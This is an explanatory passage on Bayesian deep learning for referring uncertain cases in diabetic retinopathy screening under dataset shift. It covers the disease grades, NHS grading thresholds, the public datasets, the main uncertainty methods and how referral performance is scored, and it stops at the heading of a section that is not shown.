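# Bayesian Deep Learning under Dataset Shift in Medical Imaging: The Evidence from Diabetic Retinopathy Screening

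## Retinopathy screening, dataset shift and the idea of referring uncertain cases

Bayesian deep learning is a family of methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. An ordinary network computes each prediction from one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions match labelled examples. A Bayesian neural network uses a range of plausible weights, and the spread in the resulting predictions contributes to the uncertainty estimate. The appeal in medicine is mostly practical, because if the estimate is high where the network is wrong, a clinic can leave the clear cases to software and have specialists review the rest.

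Screening for diabetic eye disease has become a standard test case for this approach. Clinic photographs seldom match the training photographs exactly because cameras and patients differ between sites, a mismatch called dataset shift. The practical value of the uncertainty estimates depends on whether they still identify the model's errors under this shift.

### The disease and its grades

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About one person in three with diabetes has some degree of it, and about one in ten has a form that threatens sight, according to the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017). Laser treatment and drugs injected into the eye can prevent vision loss. But the disease can reach an advanced stage without symptoms, so patients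 need to be screened before they notice a problem.

In most screening programmes, a technician, nurse or family doctor photographs the fundus, the inner back surface of the eye, through the pupil, and a trained grader reads the picture, often at another site. Lanzetta, Sarao and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of an effective diabetic retinopathy screening program*, consider two views of each eye enough for screening, whereas the research standard uses seven. They also note that diabetic eye disease is no longer the leading cause of blindness among working-age people in England, which began national screening in 2003.

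Graders in most countries use a five-step scale. *Classification of diabetic retinopathy* traces it to a 2002 workshop in Sydney, where 14 people from 11 countries condensed a 14-level research scale into one that ordinary clinicians could apply.

| Grade | Name | What the grader sees | Next examination | Send to an ophthalmologist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No retinopathy | No abnormalities | 1–2 years | No |
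| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in the capillaries) | 6–12 months | No |
| 2 | Moderate | Microaneurysms plus other signs, such as small haemorrhages or fatty deposits, but less than grade 3 | 3–6 months | Yes |
| 3 | Severe | 20 or more haemorrhages in each quadrant, or beaded veins in two quadrants, or abnormal small vessels within the retina in one | Under 3 months | Yes |
| 4 | Proliferative | Growth of new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye | Under 1 month | Yes |

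The last two columns give the Council's advice for well-resourced health systems. In poorer settings, the Council allows longer intervals at grades 1 and 2 but keeps the same threshold for referral. Grade 2 or worse is called referable diabetic retinopathy, though some papers call the same group "sight-threatening". Nearly all the experiments on uncertainty reduce the five grades to two classes, referable and non-referable. Clinical studies of automated screening use the same threshold, including *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia.

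The threshold for referral is a convention, and England sets it higher. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, matches the English "pre-proliferative" grade, R2, to international grade 3. An eye with microaneurysms and a few haemorrhages is grade 2 internationally and therefore referable, while an English grader would record background retinopathy and the patient would be invited back in a year. Under the current English definitions (*NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, updated in December 2025), patients with lower-risk R2 go first to photographic surveillance, and only those with higher-risk R2 go straight to hospital. The 0-to-4 scale also does not record macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can occur at any grade and can call for referral by itself.

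### Sensitivity, specificity and the NHS yardstick

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. PHE Screening's *Making the grade* (2015), a post for staff of the English programme, defines both terms this way for human graders, and the same definitions apply to software.

In the largest public dataset, roughly 192 of every 1,000 photographs show referable disease. Given 1,000 such photographs, a reader with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 163 of the 192 diseased cases and misses 29. The same reader clears 646 of the other 808 images and raises a false alarm on 162, so about half of all the alarms are false. A network outputs a probability of disease, and its operator chooses the cut-off above which an image counts as diseased. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity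 but reduces specificity. Calling every eye diseased gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Much of this literature judges systems against the figures of 85% and 80%. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) gives them as the minimum that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) sets for detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) goes further and describes them as the NHS threshold for deploying automated systems.

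That second description is too strong. The numbers come from *The management of grading quality* (2015), a quality-assurance guide for human graders. Graders in the English programme take ten 20-image tests a year. They get an amber flag and extra support if their sensitivity falls to 85% or below or their specificity falls to 80% or below. If their sensitivity falls to 80% or below, the flag is red and they stop work pending a review. The guide set these limits to identify outliers, using results from 1,200 graders and 140,000 tests. It also warns that a good test score is not evidence of good grading in daily work.

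The test images also differ from the research data. An image enters the English tests only if three high-ranking graders agree on it, which excludes many ambiguous cases of the kind that public datasets contain. The English tests also use the English cut-off for "sight-threatening" disease. Reaching 85% and 80% on research data is therefore useful for comparing papers, but it is not equivalent to passing an NHS test.

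### The referral pipeline

Leibig and colleagues model safe automation on a junior doctor who consults a more experienced colleague when unsure. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, and later Band and colleagues show the same idea in a diagram. The network takes a photograph and outputs a prediction, referable or not, with a number for its uncertainty. The prediction stands without human review unless that number exceeds a threshold, in which case a medical expert reads the image and decides.

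The word "refer" has two meanings here. When a network predicts referable disease with high certainty, the patient goes to an ophthalmologist on the basis of that prediction alone. An image can also be referred to an expert because the prediction is uncertain and may be wrong, whether it is positive or negative. The term "referral rate" always means the share of images referred for uncertainty. Researchers call it selective prediction when the network handles the cases it can predict with confidence and an expert handles the rest.

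There are two common ways to set the threshold. A clinic can fix an accuracy target and refer as many images as it takes to reach it, or it can start from its experts' working hours and refer the most uncertain images until those hours are filled. Filos and colleagues also suggest dropping the threshold and using the uncertainty to order a waiting list.

The scheme's safety depends on the uncertainty estimate, because the expert sees only the cases it flags. The expert never reviews a confident error, which is a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. If the error is a missed case of disease, the patient gets an all-clear and may not have another photograph for a year or two. Average accuracy can be high despite such errors, so researchers score uncertainty separately from accuracy.

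### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself, and more photographs of the same kind would not remove it. A blurred photograph may not show enough detail to determine the grade, and competent graders may disagree about an eye on the border between mild and moderate retinopathy. Wrong labels in the training set have a similar effect, since near-identical images can then have different grades.

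Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the training data. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well. Their predictions tend to agree on familiar kinds of images, but nothing in training makes them agree on something absent from the training set, such as a large bleed into the gel of the eye when the training images stopped at moderate disease. Their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. A deterministic network has only one set of weights, so it can express only aleatoric uncertainty.

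Either kind of uncertainty can lead to a mistake, so Band and colleagues refer images by the total of the two, the predictive uncertainty. The case for Bayesian methods under dataset shift rests mainly on the epistemic part. Unfamiliar images should produce more disagreement, and so more referrals, where the network is least reliable, but no step in training enforces this.

### What shifts in a screening programme

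Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later handles. Lanzetta and colleagues report several examples from real screening programmes.

Equipment is the obvious source of dataset shift. Where money and staff are short, a programme may replace the table-top camera with a smartphone attachment. In one comparison that Lanzetta and colleagues cite, a phone-based camera and standard seven-view photography gave the same result in 92.7% of patients, but the phone's images were of lower quality, even with dilated pupils and a chin rest to steady the head.

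Some differences between patient populations affect retinal photographs. An Indian study found that screening with cameras without pupil-dilating drops had low sensitivity and produced many ungradable images, particularly among people with dark irises. Training data drawn mostly from patients with lighter eyes would contain few such images.

The mix of disease severity can change even when the camera and region stay the same. Over eight years of a screening programme in the Canary Islands, severe and proliferative cases fell from 14% to 3%. The programme may well have caused this shift by finding the advanced cases early. The reverse problem arises when developers have too few advanced cases to train on and such cases then appear in the clinic.

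Image quality depends on screening procedure as much as on hardware. In a Spanish-led study of community screening, omitting pupil-dilating drops raised the share of patients sent to an ophthalmologist from 5% to 15%, because graders could not read the photographs.

These changes usually occur together. When a model is moved from American clinics to Indian ones, the cameras and the patients both change. If its performance also changes, an investigator cannot tell from the test result alone which of the two was responsible.

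### The datasets

Six public collections account for most of the evidence. The largest is EyePACS, which many papers call Kaggle after the competition website that released it in 2015. It holds 88,702 photographs, one of each eye of 44,351 patients, and 35,126 of the photographs are for training. The photographs come from primary care sites in California and elsewhere in the United States and were taken with several makes of device, according to *Enhancing Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Accuracy through Dual Attention Mechanism in Deep Learning* (2025). Only 19.6% of the training images are referable, and *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* reports just 1,581 at grade 3 or 4.

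Leibig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the dataset's images are ungradable by British standards, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong. More than ten ophthalmologists later helped to regrade the dataset as "Kaggle DR+". *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses this version because its labels are cleaner. The main Bayesian comparisons predate the use of these labels and rely on the original grades, so some of their "confident errors" may be correct predictions scored against wrong labels.

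APTOS 2019 comes from a second Kaggle contest, run by the Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society. The Aravind Eye Hospital gathered the images from many sites in rural India (*Graph-enhanced multimodal fusion of vascular biomarkers and deep features*), and 3,662 labelled ones are public. About 41% are referable, based on the grade counts in *Fusion of ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny backbones*, which is twice the EyePACS share. The same paper finds APTOS images more consistent in quality than a merged collection built around EyePACS, whereas Band and colleagues find them markedly noisier than EyePACS, with artefacts of their own. The labels have problems at the referral threshold, where a Spanish team regraded 9% of the "mild" images as moderate for *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The dataset is also small, which *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*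 (2025) blames for reported accuracies above 97% that do not carry over to other data.

Messidor, a French dataset, has 1,200 images graded on its own four-step scale. Leibig and colleagues describe its grade 2 as severe, so a threshold between grades 1 and 2 is not quite equivalent to the one used on EyePACS. Messidor-2 contains 1,748 images from 874 examinations, with one image of each eye per examination. It had no public grades when Leibig and colleagues wrote, but later studies use it with five-grade labels.

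DDR contains 13,673 photographs of widely varying resolution from 147 Chinese hospitals. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* notes that, besides the five grades, DDR records whether each image is gradable. This makes it useful for studying image quality. IDRiD, by contrast, has 516 sharp images from India, some with every lesion outlined. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) points out that the photographers worked under similar lighting and conditions, so success on IDRiD is weak evidence that a model will work in a clinic where conditions vary more.

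### Why this disease became the test case

Before 2019, researchers often judged new Bayesian methods on small tabular datasets with a few hundred or a few thousand rows. Filos and colleagues argued that methods which excelled on these datasets could still fail in real applications. They wanted a harder test that machine-learning researchers could run without medical training. For retinopathy, tens of thousands of expert-graded photographs were freely available, and a second public collection from another country could serve as the shifted data. Applying a referral threshold to the five grades produced a yes-or-no question with an obvious clinical meaning.

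Screening programmes already refer doubtful cases for further review. In England, every image set that the first grader marks as positive goes to a second grader, along with at least 10% of those marked normal, and a senior grader settles disagreements. Patients with unreadable photographs get a different kind of eye examination. Under NHS England's *Diabetic Eye Screening pathway overviews*, patients then go to routine recall, closer surveillance or the hospital eye service. An image that software flags as uncertain could also go to the second grader.

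## How the compared methods estimate uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network's range of plausible weights takes the form of a probability distribution called the posterior. Bayes' rule defines it for weights w and training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and is usually a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero. The likelihood, p(D | w), measures how well a given setting of the weights predicts the training labels. For a new image x, each setting gives its own probability that the disease is referable, and the Bayesian prediction is the average of these, weighted by the posterior:

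p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that this amounts to using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. Nobody can compute it exactly, because a network has too many weights and is too complicated a function of them to integrate. The ResNet-50 network in the largest retinopathy benchmark has about 25 million weights, so trying just two values for each would mean 2 to the power of 25 million combinations. Researchers instead average over a handful of sampled weight settings, and the methods differ mainly in where those samples come from.

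### The variational objective

Most of the methods use variational inference, which replaces the integral with an optimisation problem. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and adjusts its parameters to bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. The posterior itself is unknown, but minimising its divergence from q is equivalent to minimising

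KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ) − E_q[ log p(D | w) ]

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. A computer can estimate both terms. The second rewards weights that predict the training labels well. The first penalises q for departing from the prior, which stops it from shrinking to a single point. Many papers maximise the negative of this quantity and call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

### Deterministic networks

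The usual baseline uses only the weights at the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, finding that peak is the same as ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The method needs one training run and one pass through the network per prediction. Its only measure of uncertainty is the output probability, with values near 0.5 counting as uncertain.

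Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn against reading that output as confidence. The last step of a classifier converts an unbounded score to a value between 0 and 1. On an image unlike anything in the training set, the score may be very large in either direction, which puts the output close to 0 or 1 even though no training example supports it. If several plausible networks extrapolate in different directions, the average of their outputs is less extreme.

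### Mean-field variational inference and its radial variant

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the weights as independent. At each training step, the computer draws random noise ε for every weight, sets the weight to μ + σε, computes the loss on a batch of images and adjusts μ and σ to reduce it. Blundell and colleagues showed that the gradients for μ and σ can be found by scaling and shifting the gradients that ordinary training already computes. At test time, the computer draws several sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set and averages the outputs.

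The method doubles the number of trained parameters, so Filos and colleagues gave their mean-field network fewer channels to keep it within the 2.5 million parameters allowed for each single network. To keep training stable, Band and colleagues rescaled the KL term, varied its weight in cycles and tied the prior's mean to that of q, so that the penalty applied only to the spread of the weights. Memory limits also restricted them to one noise sample per training step. The resulting distribution over weights is usable, but it no longer minimises the objective given above.

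Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, attribute the instability to the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. The density is highest at the mean, but so much more of the volume is further out that almost all samples land in a thin shell, which they call a "soap bubble". For a layer of D weights, the shell lies about σ√D from the mean, or 1,000 standard deviations if there are a million weights. Samples from the shell are far apart and produce very noisy gradients. In one run on shrunken retinopathy photographs, training accuracy began to fall after about 150 epochs (passes through the training set) because the optimiser was lowering the loss through the prior term while the fit to the labels got worse.

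Their radial variant divides the noise vector by its length and multiplies it by a single random number r from a standard Gaussian:

w = μ + σ · (ε / ‖ε‖) · r

In the radial version, all directions stay equally likely, but the distance from the mean no longer grows with the size of the layer. Farquhar and colleagues tried 86 randomly chosen training configurations, and the radial version performed well in 44% of cases, compared with 11% for the standard one. The later benchmark did not reproduce this advantage. For a given σ, the radial version also makes the sampled networks more alike, so they disagree less unless training increases σ to compensate.

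### Function-space variational inference

It is very hard to work out what a Gaussian prior over millions of weights implies about how the network should treat an unfamiliar photograph. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore apply the KL penalty to the network's outputs instead of its weights. They can then choose a prior under which predictions are highly uncertain for images unlike the training data.

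This objective needs two approximations. First, the outputs have no known probability formula, because a network is a nonlinear function of its weights. For the KL term only, Rudner and colleagues substitute a linear approximation around the mean weights m:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x) · (w − m)

Here J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Gaussian weights now produce Gaussian outputs, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. Second, the objective requires the largest divergence over all finite sets of images. Rudner and colleagues estimate this by taking the largest over a few randomly drawn sets of "context points", and they call the estimate crude. At test time they sample weights from q and use the original nonlinear network.

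The benefit of function-space inference depends on the choice of context points. One experiment used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and compared their uncertainty on those photographs with their uncertainty on pictures of house numbers. When one image was drawn at random from each collection, a deterministic network gave the house number the higher uncertainty 94.7% of the time. With function-space inference, the figure was 94.8% when the context points were plain single-colour images and 98.1% when they came from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. Function-space inference is the only method in the main comparisons whose training explicitly encourages uncertainty on images from outside the training set, but choosing suitable context images for retinal screening means anticipating roughly what unfamiliar photographs will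 look like.

Band and colleagues used a reduced version in which only the final layer has random weights.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. During training, the computer randomly switches off some of the network's units for each image, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout it continues at test time. The same photograph goes through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and the user averages the outputs.

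Gal and Ghahramani gave this procedure a Bayesian justification. Switching off a unit sets a column of a weight matrix to zero, so dropout defines a distribution q over matrices with randomly zeroed columns. They showed that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the KL divergence between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that places a distribution directly on functions. The equivalence holds for networks of any depth, but it requires suitable values for the dropout rate and the weight decay. Filos and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 0.2, so the amount of randomness in their networks was partly a design choice rather than learned from the retinal images.

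A network already trained with dropout can produce uncertainty estimates without being changed or retrained. Predicting with 100 passes takes 100 times the computation of a single pass, although the passes can run in parallel.

Filos and colleagues used the same trained networks for their deterministic and dropout baselines. The deterministic baseline used one pass with dropout off, while the dropout baseline averaged 100 passes with dropout on. Any difference in referral performance between the two must therefore come from the sampling.

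### Rank-1 networks

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, wanted to avoid both the poor fit of large Bayesian networks and the expense of training several separate ones. They keep an ordinary fixed weight matrix W in each layer and multiply it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two random vectors r and s:

W′ = W ⊙ r sᵀ

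A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but only 2,000 random numbers, which are the entries of the two vectors. Variational inference learns a distribution q over these vectors, and each prediction averages over several draws from it. With so few random numbers, q can be a mixture of several distributions, which can cover quite different solutions. A mixture of ten adds just 0.4% to the memory that a ResNet-50 needs. However, the weights within a layer can vary only in the coordinated patterns that two vectors can produce.

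### Deep ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble consists of several deterministic networks that start from different random weights and train separately. The networks reach different solutions, and the ensemble averages their outputs to make a prediction. The method needs little tuning and no change to the training code, but the compute needed for training rises in proportion to the number of networks.

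Filos and colleagues, like Band and colleagues, use the narrower sense of "Bayesian deep learning", in which a deep ensemble is an alternative to a Bayesian neural network because it doesn't infer a distribution over one network's weights. Farquhar and colleagues use a broader sense that includes deep ensembles, since the members act as samples of plausible weights. However, Farquhar and colleagues call the connection to the posterior unclear.

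Researchers can also build an ensemble from Bayesian networks. Variational inference may produce a poor approximation in any single run, and averaging over several runs gives some protection against this. Ensembling Bayesian networks also makes comparisons fairer. Many papers had compared an ensemble of deterministic networks with a single Bayesian network, so Band and colleagues built three-member ensembles of every method.

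### What the methods cost

The training times in the table come from Farquhar and colleagues, who trained networks of about 15 million parameters on retinopathy photographs. The number of passes comes from Band and colleagues' benchmark, which used five for each network with random weights or dropout.

| Method | What differs between samples | Training time per epoch (minutes) | Passes per image |
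|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Nothing | 5.6 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 5.6 | 5 |
| Mean-field | Every weight | 16.0 | 5 |
| Radial | Every weight | 16.2 | 5 |
| Function-space | Final-layer weights | Not timed | 5 |
| Rank-1 | Two vectors per layer | Not timed | 5 |
| Deep ensemble of three | The whole network | 16.8 | 3 |
| Ensemble of three radial networks | The whole network, then every weight | 48.6 | 15 |

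A mean-field network thus takes about as long to train as three deterministic networks, which can train at the same time on separate machines. Tuning adds to the computing time. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 configurations for each method and task, and the whole benchmark took roughly 100 days of computing on Google's TPU chips and 20 on graphics processors. For a clinic, the computing needed for prediction probably matters more than the computing needed for training, and 15 passes per photograph is modest for a programme that does not need an answer within seconds.

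### Last-layer methods

Some recent studies take a large network already trained on retinal images, freeze it, and use it to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called features. They apply a Bayesian method only to the small final layer that converts these features into a prediction. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, does this with the 1,024 features from RETFound, a retinal foundation model, and compares three kinds of final layer.

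A variational last layer applies mean-field inference only to the final weights. The Laplace approximation first trains an ordinary final layer, then places a Gaussian around the solution whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss rises steeply as a weight changes, the data constrain that weight tightly and the Gaussian is narrow. The third method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), is designed to make uncertainty grow with an image's distance from the training data. Mardhani's version limits how much one step can stretch or compress distances between feature lists. It then passes the result through fixed random functions and estimates how well the training data cover each function.

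All three methods take little compute to train because they adjust a few thousand weights instead of millions. But they all rely on fixed features, so if RETFound maps an unfamiliar lesion to the features of a healthy eye, the final layer will give the same uncertainty estimate as it would for a healthy eye.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Whichever method supplies the samples, the arithmetic afterwards is the same. Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For two classes, with probability p of referable disease, it is

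H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when p is 0.5. If p̄ is the mean of the sampled probabilities, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p) over the samples + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total, or predictive, uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains within each sampled network. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much one would learn about the label by finding out which sampled network was correct, and it is zero when all the networks agree. In practice, researchers compute the total and aleatoric uncertainty and subtract the second from the first to get the epistemic part.

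Suppose five sampled networks give these probabilities for two photographs:

| | Sampled probabilities | Mean | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.05, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.297 | 0.396 |

Image A might be a clear photograph of an eye on the border between mild and moderate disease, for which every network gives a probability of about 0.5. On image B, four of the five networks make nearly certain but conflicting predictions, as might happen with a kind of lesion absent from the training set. The total entropy is 0.693 nats for both images. Only the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts shows that most of B's uncertainty, about 0.40 nats, is epistemic and comes from disagreement between the networks.

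Estimates from so few samples are rough. The usual estimator of total entropy is biased for any finite number of samples, as Filos and colleagues note, and converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

### What this means with two classes

This matters for nearly all the retinopathy experiments because, with two classes, total entropy depends only on how far the mean probability p̄ lies from 0.5. Ranking images by total entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how close p̄ is to 0.5. Images A and B would share a place in the referral queue, and the disagreement on B would not raise its rank.

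Mardhani's results show the identity in practice. He ranked images from the DDR dataset by entropy and then by confidence (the larger of the two class probabilities), each time referring the most uncertain 20%. Both rankings left the same 72 missed cases and 194 false alarms among the retained images.

A Bayesian method can still improve referral, but only by changing the mean prediction. Suppose a deterministic network outputs 0.95 for two photographs. Five sampled networks all output 0.95 for the first, so its mean stays at 0.95, with a total entropy of 0.199. For the second, they output 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.40. The mean drops to 0.75, the entropy rises to 0.562, and the second photograph moves up the referral queue. The disagreement raises its priority only by lowering the mean, so a photograph for which all five networks output 0.75 would have the same priority.

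Averaging has to move the wrong predictions further towards 0.5 than the right ones. If it moved every probability halfway towards 0.5, the order of the queue would not change and the expert would see the same images as before.

### Total or epistemic uncertainty?

Band and colleagues rank images by total uncertainty because either part of it can cause errors. Ranking by mutual information alone would put image A last in the queue, leaving the software to classify it even though the predicted probability is about 50%.

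The argument for using the epistemic part alone is that total entropy can hide unfamiliar images among many ordinary borderline cases. Toure and Stephens (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. They pooled 39,970 photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2, merged the two most severe grades to leave four classes, and trained a variational network that made 30 passes per image. They then referred the most uncertain 20% of images and measured the share of the remaining referable images that the network had placed in a non-referable grade. That share was 40.1% with referral by total entropy and 33.9% with referral by mutual information.

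Both figures are poor for a screening tool. The experiment also does not test dataset shift, because the training and test images came from the same pool. Using four classes may also have put total entropy at a disadvantage, since some of that entropy reflects doubt between grades 0 and 1, or between moderate and severe disease, and neither kind of doubt affects whether to refer the patient.

Toure and Stephens address this by splitting the mutual information among the grades. Each grade's share is approximately the variance of its probability across samples, divided by twice the mean probability. Referring images by the larger of the two referable grades' shares cut the proportion of missed cases to 30.2%. But when they switched from variational inference to Monte Carlo dropout, this score lost nearly all its advantage over plain mutual information, so the quality of the samples mattered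 at least as much as the formula applied to them.

With two classes, Mardhani found the opposite ordering. Mutual information left 83 missed cases and 223 false alarms on DDR, more of both than entropy did. One possible reason is the frozen network. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Toure and Stephens replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. When the whole network was Bayesian, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty. With a frozen network and a Bayesian last layer, it changed by between 0.7% and 1.8%. In that setting, mutual information no longer measured unfamiliarity alone, and the same may be true of last layers built on RETFound.

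## How uncertainty estimates are scored

Researchers score these methods' probabilities and uncertainty estimates in several ways, and a method that does well on one score can do badly on another. A claim that a method is "more reliable" therefore depends on which score was used.

### Scores for the probabilities

Accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at a given cut-off, usually 0.5. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) warns that accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. In the EyePACS test set, 19.2% of the images are referable, so a program that labeled every image non-referable would be 80.8% accurate but detect no referable cases.

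The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it does not depend on any one cut-off. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A network that gave every diseased image 0.99 and every healthy image 0.90 would have an AUC of 1, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it would classify every image as diseased.

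Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and lower is better. It penalises confident errors heavily. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence scores 4.6, compared with 0.69 for an undecided prediction of 0.5. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise NLL for mixing the ranking of the predictions with their calibration. A lower NLL therefore need not mean that referral catches more errors.

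Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The researcher sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. A network that gave every EyePACS image a 19.2% chance of disease would have an ECE of zero and be useless.

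ECE can also be very poor when referral works well. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulated two models that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. The second model's confidence is the same set of values compressed into the range 0.9 to 1. Their ECEs were 0.02 and 0.45, but a clinic that referred the least confident fifth of cases would refer the same ones with either model.

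Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. On APTOS it roughly halved the ECE of Mardhani's ordinary last layer, from 0.035 to 0.019, but did not change its 17 missed cases and 27 false alarms. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude more generally in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such rescaling does little for selective prediction because it rarely changes how the images rank by confidence.

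### Scores for the uncertainty

Bernhardt and colleagues prefer to score the confidence ranking directly. Their error-detection AUROC (also abbreviated AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Both models in their simulation scored 0.82. This measure does not depend on the number of errors, so a network wrong on 40% of images can score as well as one wrong on 5%.

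AUROC for detecting shifted images measures how often a random shifted image has higher uncertainty than a random in-domain one. But a clinic needs to find the errors, and the network may classify a photograph from a new camera correctly. Detecting shifted images also doesn't make the predictions on them more accurate. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, the method that best separated severe disease from the in-domain images classified only 54% of the severe images correctly.

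Researchers had often tested new methods on calibration or shift detection and hoped that the gains would carry over to finding errors. Bernhardt and colleagues compared how well nine confidence scores found errors on six medical datasets, including EyePACS, mostly using test images without any deliberate shift. None consistently beat the ordinary network's output probability.

### Building a referral curve

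A referral curve comes closer to how a clinic would use uncertainty estimates. The researcher runs the network on a labelled test set, then removes images in order, starting with the most uncertain. After each removal, the researcher recalculates accuracy or AUC on the remaining images and plots it against the share removed.

Two reference curves help interpret the result. If referral is random, the retained images are a random sample of the full set, so accuracy and AUC stay flat, as Filos and colleagues found with their random baseline. If the uncertainty ranking is perfect, every misclassified image is referred before any correctly classified one. Accuracy on the retained images is then a/c until no errors remain, and 1 after that, where a is the accuracy before referral and c is the fraction of images retained.

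The opposite case is a reversed ranking, in which all the correct predictions leave first. Accuracy is then 1 − (1 − a)/c, and it falls to zero once only errors remain. For a network that starts at 85%:

| Referral rate | Perfect ranking | Random referral | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 94% | 85% | 83% |
| 15% | 100% | 85% | 82% |
| 30% | 100% | 85% | 79% |
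| 50% | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| 70% | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| 85% | 100% | 85% | 0% |

A reversed uncertainty ranking is worse for a clinic than a random one, because the clinic would follow it without knowing it was reversed. Band and colleagues, in the appendix to their benchmark, call random uncertainty the worst possible case. That is true in the sense that random numbers carry no information, while anyone who knew a ranking was reversed could correct it. A network could produce a reversed ranking under dataset shift if it assigned low uncertainty to unfamiliar lesions and high uncertainty to ordinary eyes.

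No real system reaches the perfect curve, partly because some images are ambiguous to any reader. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall into five parts: ambiguous labels, a network too limited for the task, bad ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes dataset shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that the shortfall grew as the shift increased, in tests that included cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

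### The area under a referral curve

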